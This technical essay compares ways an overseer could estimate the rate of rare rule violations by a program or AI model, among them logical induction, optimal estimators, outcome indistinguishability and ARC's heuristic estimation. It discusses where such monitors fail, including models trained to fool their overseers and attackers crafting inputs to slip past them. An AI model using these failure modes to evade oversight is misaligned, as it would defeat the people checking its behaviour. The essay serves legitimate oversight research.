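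To see why, suppose a trader exploits the original market. We can build a second trader that exploits the altered one. Its code includes the finite list of original prices for the altered days, and it uses these in its calculations instead of the real ones. It therefore places exactly the same orders as the first trader. The two traders' worth can differ only because they paid different prices on the altered days, and this difference never exceeds some fixed amount. The second trader therefore also has limited losses and unlimited gains. The same argument works in the other direction, so either both markets are logical inductors or neither is.

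Suppose the overseer plans to retire the filing program on day 1,000,000. It could take a logical inductor, set the credence in every violation to 0 until then, and let every run proceed. It could also set every credence to 1 and hold every run. Both sequences meet the criterion, so the criterion alone can't determine any decision the overseer makes before that date.

The algorithm described earlier does better than the criterion requires. Its trading firm never gains more than 1 in total, and all the firm's members other than trader k with budget b lose at most 2 between them, so that trader contributes at most 3. Since the firm scales the trader's orders by 2^(-k-b), by any given day the trader on its own could have gained at most 3 × 2^(k+b). This guarantee is very weak, though. For trader 20 with a budget of 1, the limit is about 6.3 million, so if the trader gained 0.5 on each mispriced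 claim, the market could misprice more than 12 million claims before it had to stop. A trader with a useful test for bad requests would come much later in the list than 20th, so its limit would be much higher.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's account of logical uncertainty "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical." The algorithm is extremely slow, and nobody can direct it to the claim that a decision depends on. They suggest trying something similar in a limited domain, with a small collection of fast traders and a standard approximation method to find roughly stable prices. They say that whether this would learn logical patterns well is an empirical question.

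### Computable credences are never fully coherent

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that no other method can give the overseer coherent credences from the start, at least for a language that includes arithmetic. They start from two demands that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made of any system of inductive logic. Its language should be rich enough to state scientific hypotheses, and its probabilities should be accessible to the people meant to reason with them. They take these to mean that the language should include arithmetic and that an algorithm should be able to compute the probabilities.

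No computable function can give probability 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic and also obey the addition law. Under that law, if two claims provably exclude each other, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. If such a function existed, we could go through all the sentences of arithmetic in order and accept either each sentence or its negation, keeping the joint probability of everything accepted so far above 0. At least one of the two options always works, and we can find one by computing both probabilities more and more precisely until one is known to be above 0. The accepted sentences never contradict each other or the axioms, since a contradiction has probability 0. We would then have an algorithm that answers every question in arithmetic consistently with the axioms, which contradicts Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

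At best, an algorithm can compute the right probability in the limit. Its guesses converge to that probability, but nobody can tell how close the current guess is, or even whether it is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues consider this useless in practice. Statisticians also rely on results about limits, but they usually know how fast their estimates converge, and sensible scientists check the rate before trusting an estimate from a finite sample.

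A logical inductor's limiting prices are an example of such a function. Its credences on any given day are not, because an algorithm can compute them exactly, so they must be incoherent somewhere. Mercier and colleagues suggest looking for a middle ground in which a reasoner need not know all theorems but does conclude B once it has learned A and that A implies B. Hacking made a much similar proposal in 1967.

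### The criterion as a standard of rationality

One reply to these complaints is that the logical induction criterion is a standard of rationality, not a tool. The ban on Dutch books doesn't determine the overseer's credence about tomorrow's requests either. A coherent overseer could start at 0.1% or 90%, and few people think this makes probability theory worthless.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) goes further. It says that there can be no theory of how best to spend ten hours of computing on any given problem, or of what odds to bet at on Goldbach's conjecture, and that we have to settle for agents that learn to do well over a long series of problems.

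I. J. Good and his successors would probably have accepted this defence, and it seems right in theory. But the comparison with Dutch books fails in a way that matters to an overseer. If the overseer's credences in a violation and in no violation add up to 1.10, anyone can show immediately that they are incoherent, whereas no finite record of credences, however absurd, can show that their source is not a logical inductor. An overseer with a year of records from two sources therefore can't use the logical induction criterion to choose between them.

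### Minimising expected squared error

Another approach is to ask for credences that are as accurate as possible on average. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, introduces the idea with a bet on whether the number on a passing car's licence plate, 7614829, is prime. About 1 in 16 numbers of this size is prime. This one is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, which raises the chance by a factor of 2 × 3/2 × 5/4, to a little over 20%. That is a sensible credence for someone without time to try larger divisors, although the number is not prime, since it equals 271 × 28,099.

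Kosoy doesn't try to assign a credence to every sentence of a formal language. The theory instead starts from a set of yes-or-no questions and a distribution D_k over them for each size k. For the filing program, k could be the maximum length of a request, again assuming a version that accepts requests of any length. Write t(x) = 1 if the answer to question x is yes and t(x) = 0 if it is no. An estimator P, which must run in time polynomial in k, is optimal if for every other such estimator Q

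E[(P(k, x) − t(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(k, x) − t(x))²] + ε(k),

where the averages are over questions x drawn from D_k, and ε(k) is negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and so on.

Squared error is a good measure because an estimator minimizes its expected error by reporting its actual credence. If 0.2% of requests lead to a violation and the estimator can't distinguish them from the rest, reporting a credence of c gives an expected squared error of 0.002(1 − c)² + 0.998c², which is lowest at c = 0.002.

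Optimal estimators behave much like ordinary probabilities. Kosoy proves that they are calibrated under some conditions, and that any two for the same problem give nearly the same answers on average. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), then always answering 1/2 is optimal for some questions, because no efficient estimator does noticeably better.

Whether an optimal estimator exists depends on what extra information it is given. Kosoy's first existence theorem allows advice, a short string that depends on k and the computing time but not on the question. With advice and a somewhat looser error term, every problem has an optimal estimator, because the advice can be the best program of a given length. Finding that program may take a great deal of computation or even be impossible. Kosoy suggests thinking of such an estimator as one that answers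 quickly after a slow preparation.

The other existence theorem is more useful. It applies to problems for which one can efficiently generate random questions together with their answers, or unbiased estimates of the answers. This is sometimes possible even if the questions are hard. For instance, nobody knows a fast way to factor large numbers, but anyone can multiply two large primes and get a number whose factors they know. Kosoy gives an explicit estimator for such problems, which generates l⁴ questions with answers, tries every program of up to l bits on all of them with a time limit, and uses the program with the lowest total squared error to answer a new question.

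Even with l = 20, the estimator has to test about 2.1 million programs on 160,000 questions each, which takes some 336 billion trial runs, and very little fits into a 20-bit program. By a standard statistical bound, there is a 99% probability that the chosen program's expected squared error would be within about 0.016 of the best program's. But if violations occur on 0.2% of requests, always answering 0 has an error of 0.002, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the chosen program would do better than that.

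Some problems have no optimal estimator if estimators can't use advice. Suppose all questions of size k have the same answer, so one bit of advice for each k is enough to answer them perfectly. Kosoy shows that an estimator that is optimal without advice remains optimal when its competitors may use a fixed number of advice bits. An optimal estimator for this problem would therefore have to be practically perfect, so if no efficient estimator without advice is practically perfect, the problem has no optimal estimator without advice.

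This kind of optimality has two weaknesses for the overseer. The error term only has to vanish as k grows, so the overseer could again replace the credences on all requests up to any fixed length and still have an optimal estimator. Squared error also barely changes when an estimator gets better at predicting rare events. The earlier test that flags a tenth of the requests cuts the overseer's average loss per run from 1 to 0.1, but reduces the expected squared error only from 0.001996 to 0.00196.

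### Credences that pass every test in a class

Credences are outcome indistinguishable if no test in a given class can distinguish the true answers from answers drawn at random with those credences as their probabilities. Unlike the standards described so far, this standard makes sense for a fixed set of tests and a fixed amount of computing. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2021. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a protocol for debates between AI systems.

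Suppose requests are drawn at random from some distribution. For each request x, let o(x) be 1 if x leads to a violation and 0 if it doesn't, and let p(x) be the overseer's credence that it does. A test takes the request, the credence and an answer, and either accepts or rejects. The answer is either the true one, o(x), or a made-up one that is 1 with probability p(x) and 0 otherwise. The test's advantage is the difference between how often it accepts true answers and how often it accepts made-up ones. The credences are outcome indistinguishable up to δ if no test in the class has an advantage above δ.

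For example, suppose the overseer gives every request a credence of 0.002, but all the violations come from the tenth of requests that contain a relative path. Consider the test that accepts if the request contains a relative path and the answer is "violation". It accepts 0.2% of the time with true answers but only 0.02% of the time with made-up ones, so it has an advantage of 0.0018.

A simple loop produces credences that pass all the tests:

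1. Start with a credence of 0.5 for every request.
2. Look for a test with an advantage above δ. If there is none, stop.
3. Let a(x) be 1 if the test accepts only the answer "violation" on request x, −1 if it accepts only "no violation", and 0 if its verdict doesn't depend on the answer. Add δ × a(x) to each credence p(x), or subtract it if the test accepts made-up answers more often than true ones. Keep all credences between 0 and 1, and go back to step 2.

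The loop has to stop because every correction makes the credences more accurate. The test's advantage is the size of the average of a(x)(o(x) − p(x)). If this average is positive, the correction lowers the average squared error by at least

2δ × E[a(x)(o(x) − p(x))] − δ² × E[a(x)²] > 2δ² − δ² = δ²,

and the negative case works the same way. Keeping the credences between 0 and 1 can only reduce the error further. The average squared error is never above 1, so the loop makes fewer than 1/δ² corrections, or 400 for δ = 0.05. (It actually makes fewer than 100, since the error is 0.25 when all credences are 0.5.)

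To get a credence for a new request, the overseer runs the tests from those corrections, at most a few hundred, and adds up the results. It knows in advance how long this will take, and the time doesn't depend on how long the filing program would need. Finding the tests can take much longer, especially if the class is large.

Multicalibration, a closely related idea from research on fairness in machine learning, requires credences to be calibrated within every group in some collection, as well as overall. For example, among requests with a relative path and a credence of about 2%, about 2% should lead to violations, and the same should hold for requests over 500 bytes and for any other group in the collection. In the example above, giving every request a credence of 0.002 is calibrated overall, but not among requests with a relative path. The overseer can get approximate multicalibration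 from the loop by including tests that accept if the request is in a certain group, the credence is in a certain range, and the answer is "violation". Very rare groups get little protection, because a group that makes up 1 in 10,000 requests can never give such a test an advantage above 0.0001.

A δ of 0.05 is far too large for the filing program. If 0.2% of runs violate the rule, even a credence of 0 for every request passes all possible tests, because the true and made-up answers differ on only 0.2% of requests. One of these tests accepts if the overseer would let the run proceed and the answer is "violation". If this test has an advantage of at most δ, the rate at which violations get through is within δ of the rate the credences imply. Each violation that gets through causes a loss of 1,000, so the expected loss per run is within 1,000δ of the overseer's estimate. With δ = 0.05, the estimate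 could be off by as much as 50, while holding every run would mean a loss of only 1 per run.

A margin of 0.1 requires δ = 0.0001. If the overseer starts with credences of 0 instead of 0.5, the initial squared error is only 0.002, and the loop needs at most 200,000 corrections. That may be feasible, but the overseer also has to measure the tests' advantages accurately, using requests whose outcomes it already knows. With a class of a million tests, it would need roughly 30 million such requests to measure every advantage to within 0.00005.

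The main limitation of the approach is that it needs these known answers. To get them, the overseer has to finish a large sample of runs, and the guarantee then covers only requests from the same distribution. It doesn't cover an attacker who sends the one bad request out of 10^2408. If the overseer can finish only the short runs, the guarantee doesn't cover the long ones either.

Joint credences about several related claims take more computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues need them for q claims, which means a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of answers. They find these probabilities with online gradient descent, which also makes a series of small corrections, and the resulting estimator's size grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q)/δ². For δ = 0.05, this expression is about 51,000 for two claims and over 4 trillion for ten.

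### Learning which advice to follow

The overseer doesn't need credences if it can learn to make good decisions without them. In Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's theory of bounded inductive rationality, an agent faces a series of decisions and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each choice. For the filing program, we can set the reward to 1 minus a thousandth of the loss, so a hold gives 0.999, a clean run gives 1 and a violation gives 0.

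The agent also states an estimate of the reward it will get, and it considers a set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis recommends an option for every decision and promises a certain reward. The theory has two requirements:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have good grounds for ignoring it. It has to follow the hypothesis's recommendation on some occasions, and the rewards on those occasions must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

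Together these requirements make the agent do at least as well as any hypothesis whose promises are reliably met. One hypothesis recommends holding every run and promises a reward of 0.999. It is always right, so the agent can't have grounds for ignoring it, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.999. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must also be at least 0.999 in the long run. Another hypothesis recommends holding flagged requests and letting the others proceed, and promises 0.999 for each held request and 1 for each of the others. If the test flags a tenth of all requests, including every violation, this hypothesis is always right too, and the agent's average loss per run must fall to 0.1 or less.

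Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with auctions. For each decision, every hypothesis recommends an option and bids the reward it promises, or less if its wealth doesn't cover that. The highest bidder pays its bid, the agent follows its recommendation, and the bidder receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much therefore loses wealth until others outbid it. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance every round, so that none is shut out forever. In the paper's example, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. Its total allowance grows without limit, but the amount paid to all hypotheses together in each round shrinks towards 0. The agent needs more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly.

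This approach gives clear guidance about a program that breaks its rule exactly when the overseer lets it proceed, unlike a logical inductor's credences. The auction agent gets a reward of 0 whenever it allows a run and 0.999 whenever it holds one, so it learns to hold nearly all of them. It never needs to know what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Oesterheld and colleagues don't calculate expected rewards from a logical inductor's credences because that would require credences about the results of options the agent doesn't take.

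But the agent learns by trying things, which here means letting violations through. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list always recommends letting the run proceed and promises 1. Its allowance over the first million rounds adds up to about 14, enough to let through about 14 violations, each causing a loss of 1,000. An overseer could tolerate this if the violations were misplaced files, but not if a single one would be a catastrophe.

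An agent can also take a very long time to follow good advice. Under the same allowance, the fifth hypothesis on the list receives a total of 1 only after about 40 billion rounds. Until then, it can't bid close to 1 unless it first wins some rounds with lower bids. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their agents are guaranteed to behave sensibly only in the limit.

### Comparing the four standards

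| Standard | What it promises | When | For which questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | No efficient trader can make unlimited gains at limited risk | In the limit, with no computable bound on the wait | All sentences of a formal language |
| Optimal polynomial-time estimators | No efficient estimator has a noticeably lower expected squared error | As the size of the questions grows | Questions drawn from a stated distribution |
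| Outcome indistinguishability | No test in a chosen class has an advantage above δ | After fewer than 1/δ² corrections | Claims drawn from the same distribution as a sample with known answers |
| Bounded inductive rationality | An average reward at least as high as any efficient hypothesis reliably promises | In the limit | Repeated decisions with rewards that the agent observes |

An overseer that needs usable credences by a deadline should therefore aim for outcome indistinguishability, if it can finish enough runs to learn from. This works for claims about individual requests but not for the claim that no run ever breaks the rule, because that is a single claim and not a random draw from a population of similar claims with known answers. Of the four standards, only logical induction guarantees much about that claim, and only in the limit.

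Runs that are too long to finish even once are a problem for all four. The overseer can learn from short runs and apply the resulting credences to long ones, but that assumes long runs go wrong about as often as short ones, and in the same ways. A counter that overflows after a billion steps would make that assumption false. No sample of short runs would reveal the overflow, though the overseer could find the counter by reading the code.

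## Estimating behaviour from a program's structure

Short test runs would never reveal the slow counter in the filing program, but an overseer who found it in the code could estimate how often it leads to a bad write. Mathematicians often make similar estimates of quantities they can't calculate. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, has been trying since 2022 to make such reasoning precise enough for an algorithm to carry out. If that worked, an overseer could estimate a very small violation rate without first seeing a violation in a test.

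### The presumption of independence

Suppose the overseer reads the code and finds that a bad write happens only if three conditions hold. The request must contain a relative path (1 in 10 requests), the program's record of the directory must be out of date (1 in 50), and a helper routine must return an error (1 in 50). The overseer knows nothing about how these conditions are related, so it multiplies the three numbers and gets 1 in 25,000. That is well below 1 in 1,000, so it lets runs proceed. Then it notices that the helper routine returns an error exactly when the record is out of date. Since those two conditions always occur together, the estimate rises to 1 in 500, and the overseer should hold every run.

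In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) use "presumption of independence" to mean treating two quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to relate them. Their main example is the twin prime conjecture, which is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody had proved this when they wrote, but a short argument makes it plausible.

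A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N. This number grows without limit as N does. If we also treat the pairs as independent of one another, there are infinitely many twin primes with probability 1.

The same argument also gives infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1 with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

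We can correct both estimates by accounting for how divisibility by small primes relates the two numbers. Both x and x + 2 are odd for half of all x, rather than the quarter we would expect if the two were independent, so the twin prime estimate doubles. Neither number is divisible by 3 for a third of all x, rather than the expected 4/9, so the estimate then falls by a quarter. After we correct for the remaining primes, it is about 32% above N/(ln N)². For x and x + 1, the correction for 2 reduces the estimate to zero, because the two numbers are never both odd.

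Such an estimate can be wrong by chance. The argument predicts about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, and there are four. It can also be wrong because of a connection that nobody has noticed, and Christiano and colleagues stress that the probabilities don't account for this. The overseer therefore has to adjust the figure of 1 in 25,000 for its own estimate of the chance that it missed something before using it as a credence. In the example, a chance of about one half that errors and out-of-date records always coincide would raise the credence to 1 in 1,000.

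Christiano and colleagues took a random sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the 105. This suggests that the method applies widely, but it is little help in judging how often the arguments are right, because the problems were unsolved.

### What a heuristic estimator should do

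A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts or rejects the proof. A heuristic estimator is an algorithm that instead takes a formal quantity Y, such as the filing program's violation rate over a stated distribution, and a set of arguments Π about Y. It returns a best guess, G(Y | Π), which further arguments can revise. It always gives an answer, even with no arguments, but it doesn't look for arguments itself.

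*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this by estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Without any arguments, each of the twenty digits is treated as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 lowers it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

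The 2022 paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have:

1. Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
2. It is linear, so that G(aX + bY | Π) = a G(X | Π) + b G(Y | Π).
3. It respects proofs. Anyone with a proof that X is at least 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of X from ever being negative.
4. Irrelevant arguments don't change its estimates.
5. Repeating or reordering arguments doesn't change them either.
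6. If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, then G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π) × G(Y | Π).

Some simple estimators fail badly. One collects all the proven bounds on a quantity and returns the midpoint. If nobody can prove anything about two bits A and B, this estimator gives 1/2 to each of the four combinations of their values. These estimates add up to 2, although exactly one combination must hold, so the estimator isn't linear.

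Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties, and the fourth and sixth have no formal definition. They deliberately did not require every valid argument to improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1 and the proof has made the estimate worse. This matters for an overseer that gets its arguments from someone else, because even valid arguments can make its estimates less accurate.

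The 2024 paper adds that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If it predicts that another argument will raise its estimate, the estimate should already be higher. Logical inductors meet a similar condition on their later credences, but only in the limit. An estimator could meet the paper's requirement just by treating questions about its own output as a special case, so Christiano and colleagues also consider a test that prevents this. The errors must average zero over a known distribution of problems and be uncorrelated with a chosen set of predictors. However, they show that for products of jointly normal variables, computing such an estimator is #P-hard if it must be a linear combination of the predictors. That makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logic puzzle.

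A logical inductor given the twin prime argument would change its credence in response only after it had seen arguments of this kind lead to good predictions. A heuristic estimator should respond immediately, which an overseer needs if it has an argument about one program and no track record for that kind of argument.

### Correlations in a circuit

A small logic circuit shows how assuming independence can give a wrong estimate. Let a, b and c be independent, fair random bits, and consider the circuit (a AND b) AND (a AND c). Each inner gate outputs 1 with probability 1/4, so treating the two gates as independent gives a probability of 1/16 that the circuit outputs 1. The true probability is 1/8, because the circuit outputs 1 exactly when all three bits are 1. The estimate is too low because the inner gates share the input a, which makes them more likely to output 1 together.

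We can correct the estimate by tracking the covariance of the two gates, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. AND multiplies bits, so the gates compute ab and ac. Since a, b and c are independent, the covariance equals the variance of a times the averages of b and c, or 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16. Adding this to the first estimate of 1/16 gives 1/8.

Trying all eight inputs would have been quicker. But a 1,000-byte request has 8,000 bits, and nobody can try every combination of those, whereas a circuit with a million gates has only about 500 billion pairs of gates to track.

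Pairs aren't always enough. Suppose a program gives every request exactly one of three labels, each with probability 1/3. No two labels ever occur together, so each pair has a covariance of 0 − 1/9 = −1/9. If we use these covariances and presume that there is no further three-way relationship, the estimated probability that a request gets all three labels is

(1/3)³ + 3 × (1/3) × (−1/9) = −2/27.

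Christiano and colleagues found the same problem in their best candidate, which uses arguments to choose which correlations to track and often returns probabilities below 0 or above 1. This violates respect for proofs, since probabilities are provably never negative. Rounding −2/27 up to 0 doesn't solve the problem, because the estimates for the eight possible combinations of labels, which added up to 1, would then add up to more than 1, and the estimator would no longer be linear.

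### From circuits to neural networks

Means and covariances are the first two kinds of cumulant, a family of statistics that describe a probability distribution. Third-order cumulants measure three-way relationships that the means and covariances don't account for, and higher orders extend this to larger groups of variables. For a normal distribution, all cumulants above the second order are zero. Cumulant propagation estimates the cumulants of each layer of a network from those of the previous layer, and drops those above some order K.

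Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) applied this to multilayer perceptrons in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. In these simple networks, every unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed function to it, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The task was to estimate a particular network's average output from its weights when the inputs are independent standard normal numbers.

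The mean and variance of a weighted sum are easy to calculate. If a unit adds two independent standard normal inputs with weights 0.6 and 0.8, the sum has mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The average of ReLU on this sum is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, which can be calculated without sampling. But the outputs of ReLU aren't normally distributed, so the algorithm has to approximate from here on. The approximation is better in a wide network, because each unit in the next layer adds many weakly related terms, and such sums are close to normal.

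For a fixed number of layers, the mean squared error is of order 1/n^K, where n is the width. The algorithm has to treat powers of a single unit's output more exactly because a unit's relationship with itself doesn't weaken as the network gets wider, whereas different units in a wide network are only weakly related. When Wu and colleagues removed this adjustment and a related one, the error stopped shrinking with width.

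They prove that the best version of their algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε². Sampling needs time of order n²/ε², because it takes about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomials in place of ReLU, and an ε² of order 1/n² or smaller.

The experiments used ReLU networks and took the true averages from about 17 billion samples. At width 256, the best versions of the algorithm outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers. With four hidden layers, the factor was mostly between 10 and 100, and sometimes above 100. With eight hidden layers, the algorithm fell behind sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current code spends most of its running time on other steps.

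An overseer would benefit most from these estimates when the event is rare. Wu and colleagues made the networks output 1 if a final sum exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, and estimated the probability of a 1. Their algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. If the true probability is p, sampling N runs gives a typical error of about √(p/N). With 5,695 runs, this error is larger than p when p is below 1 in 5,695, so always answering 0 would be more accurate than sampling. The algorithm's relative error stayed under 30% down to probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, and it beat all the alternatives they tried down to nearly 1 in 57 million.

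But the networks in these tests were untrained, with random weights. Training could create the kind of high-order relationships that the algorithm drops. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the smaller network became less random as it learned. They expect that an estimator for trained networks will have to separate the structure created by training from the remaining randomness, and will probably need a record of the training to do so.

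### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods on three small trained language models with one, two and four layers. Such a model reads a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every possible next token. For each of eight distributions of random inputs, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code, they estimated how often a particular token would get the highest score. They chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which they had measured with about 4.3 billion runs per distribution and model. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs.

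Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution where the rare output is more common and then corrects for the change. If all bad writes come from requests with a relative path, and these make up a tenth of all requests, the overseer can test only those requests and divide the observed rate by 10. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) makes each input token more likely if it tends to raise the target's score. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can also find tokens that raise the score only in combination.

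The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activity. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) assumes that the gap between the target's score and the highest score is normally distributed. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the activity just before the output on 65,536 inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then applies the presumption of independence to the parts and combines every first part with every second part, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial records.

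If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the loss is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. A perfect estimate has a loss of 0, one that is ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one that is ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. Wu and Hilton report these averages over the eight distributions:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
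| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling was the most accurate method, but even its best result on the four-layer model was slightly worse than overestimating every probability tenfold. QLD improved with more samples, then levelled off while still less accurate than the sampling methods, so its remaining error comes from the independence assumption.

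The reason to pursue methods like QLD anyway is that importance sampling has to find an input that produces the rare output. Suppose a program misbehaves only if SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, turns the request into one particular string of 256 bits. Finding such a request is infeasible, but it's easy to estimate the probability as 2^−256 by treating the function's output as random. (That is no comfort if whoever wrote the program picked the string by starting from a request they already had.)

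The ranking also depended on an adjustment that an overseer couldn't make. Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, because importance sampling often returned exactly 0, which has an infinite loss. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that nobody would have those probabilities in practice, and instead use a loss that stays finite at 0. On the same models and inputs, they found that importance sampling frequently returned 0 for the rarest tokens, and that QLD systematically overestimated probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

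Parulekar and Liu add a method that reaches a rare event in stages. To estimate a probability of 1 in a million, it could estimate six successive steps of 1 in 10, each time keeping the internal states closest to producing the target and generating variations of them. When overestimates and underestimates count about equally, this method beats every other method on the one- and four-layer models and ties with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates count much more, QLD does better because it tends to overestimate. The new method still relies on a simplified model of the network's internal activity that treats its coordinates as independent, and it sometimes underestimates badly when that model is wrong.

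An overseer who loses 1,000 from a missed violation and 1 from a hold might therefore choose QLD. But that choice would rely on a bias that happens to be in the right direction, and another network might not have the same bias.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC has since adopted a more definite goal of doing at least as well as random sampling without relying on it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls the underlying conjecture the matching sampling principle. The principle concerns mechanistic estimates, which an algorithm computes from a program's inner workings without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles sampled behaviour.

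ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but an example shows how a mechanistic estimate differs from one based on sampling. Suppose a program has 2^n possible inputs, a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0, and it then outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs. A sampling estimate of the average would be 1. A mechanistic estimate would be only 100/2^n, because the argument gives no reason to expect the other inputs to behave like the ones tested. If the program does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, and the estimator should change its answer once it has that explanation.

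To state the principle, let M_θ(c, x) be the output of a network, or any other program, with parameters θ. In the filing example, c could be the user, x the text of the request, and the output 1 for a bad write and 0 otherwise. The conjecture is that for every type of program M there is a mechanistic estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π about as long as θ or shorter, such that for every ε

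E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))],

and G takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the program. The right-hand side is the average squared error of sampling with that many runs. The users are there to close a loophole. If there were only one average to estimate, π could simply contain the answer, but a short explanation can't list a separate answer for every possible c.

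An overseer cannot use an explanation that nobody can find. ARC therefore has a second version of the conjecture, in which another algorithm tracks the network's training and builds up the explanation in about the time the training takes. ARC thinks that avoiding a catastrophe would easily justify doubling the computation used for training.

This approach rests on what ARC researcher Michael Winer calls the no-coincidence principle in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). According to this principle, if something happens that a good heuristic argument would make extremely unlikely, there must be a structural reason for it. For example, treating each number's chance of being prime as independent predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes, but there is only one (2 and 3), because every second number is even. If the principle is true, then whenever a mechanistic estimate is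 far off, someone could in theory point out the structure it missed.

Winer, who says he isn't speaking for ARC as a whole, gives another example from number theory. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. To estimate the average of λ up to 2^30, one can start from 0, presuming that the two values are equally common and that different numbers are unrelated. Calculating one value then moves the estimate by only 1/2^30. Mathematicians have long known that the two values are equally common in the long run. When Winer wrote, they had not proved that different numbers behave as if unrelated. But the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge has since proved, implies that the running total of λ stays about as small as it would for random coin flips.

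*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes several other problems with random instances on which ARC has matched sampling, such as estimating what share of all possible assignments satisfies a random logical formula. The full conjecture is much bolder, and Wu and colleagues note that it would let us estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play. By 2025, ARC had made only partial progress on networks with structure, for the case of one very wide hidden layer of random weights and a trained output layer. Winer wrote in 2026 that ARC didn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag."

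### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, who spent a year at ARC, doubts that these methods will produce useful estimates for real AI systems. In *Low Probability Estimation*, he imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. Suppose each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties were independent, the chance of all three appearing together would be 8 in a trillion, but people who write unkind prompts may well write untrue ones too. That correlation depends on the people writing the prompts, so studying the model's weights won't reveal it.

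When Matolcsi was at ARC, the usual reply was that an overseer only needs to know such probabilities as well as the model does. Matolcsi writes that he tried hard to understand this and still can't explain it. Winer gives a clearer answer, which is that an overseer may learn about the inputs from samples as long as it analyses the model mechanistically. The model needs this analysis because training may have shaped it to fool its overseers, whereas natural inputs aren't designed to fool them. For the filing program, the overseer would collect real requests to see how often relative paths and other features occur together, then work out from the code what the program does with them.

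This seems reasonable for ordinary users, but an attacker writes requests to fool the overseer, and past requests are a poor guide to them. Winer also says ARC has spent very little time on the problem.

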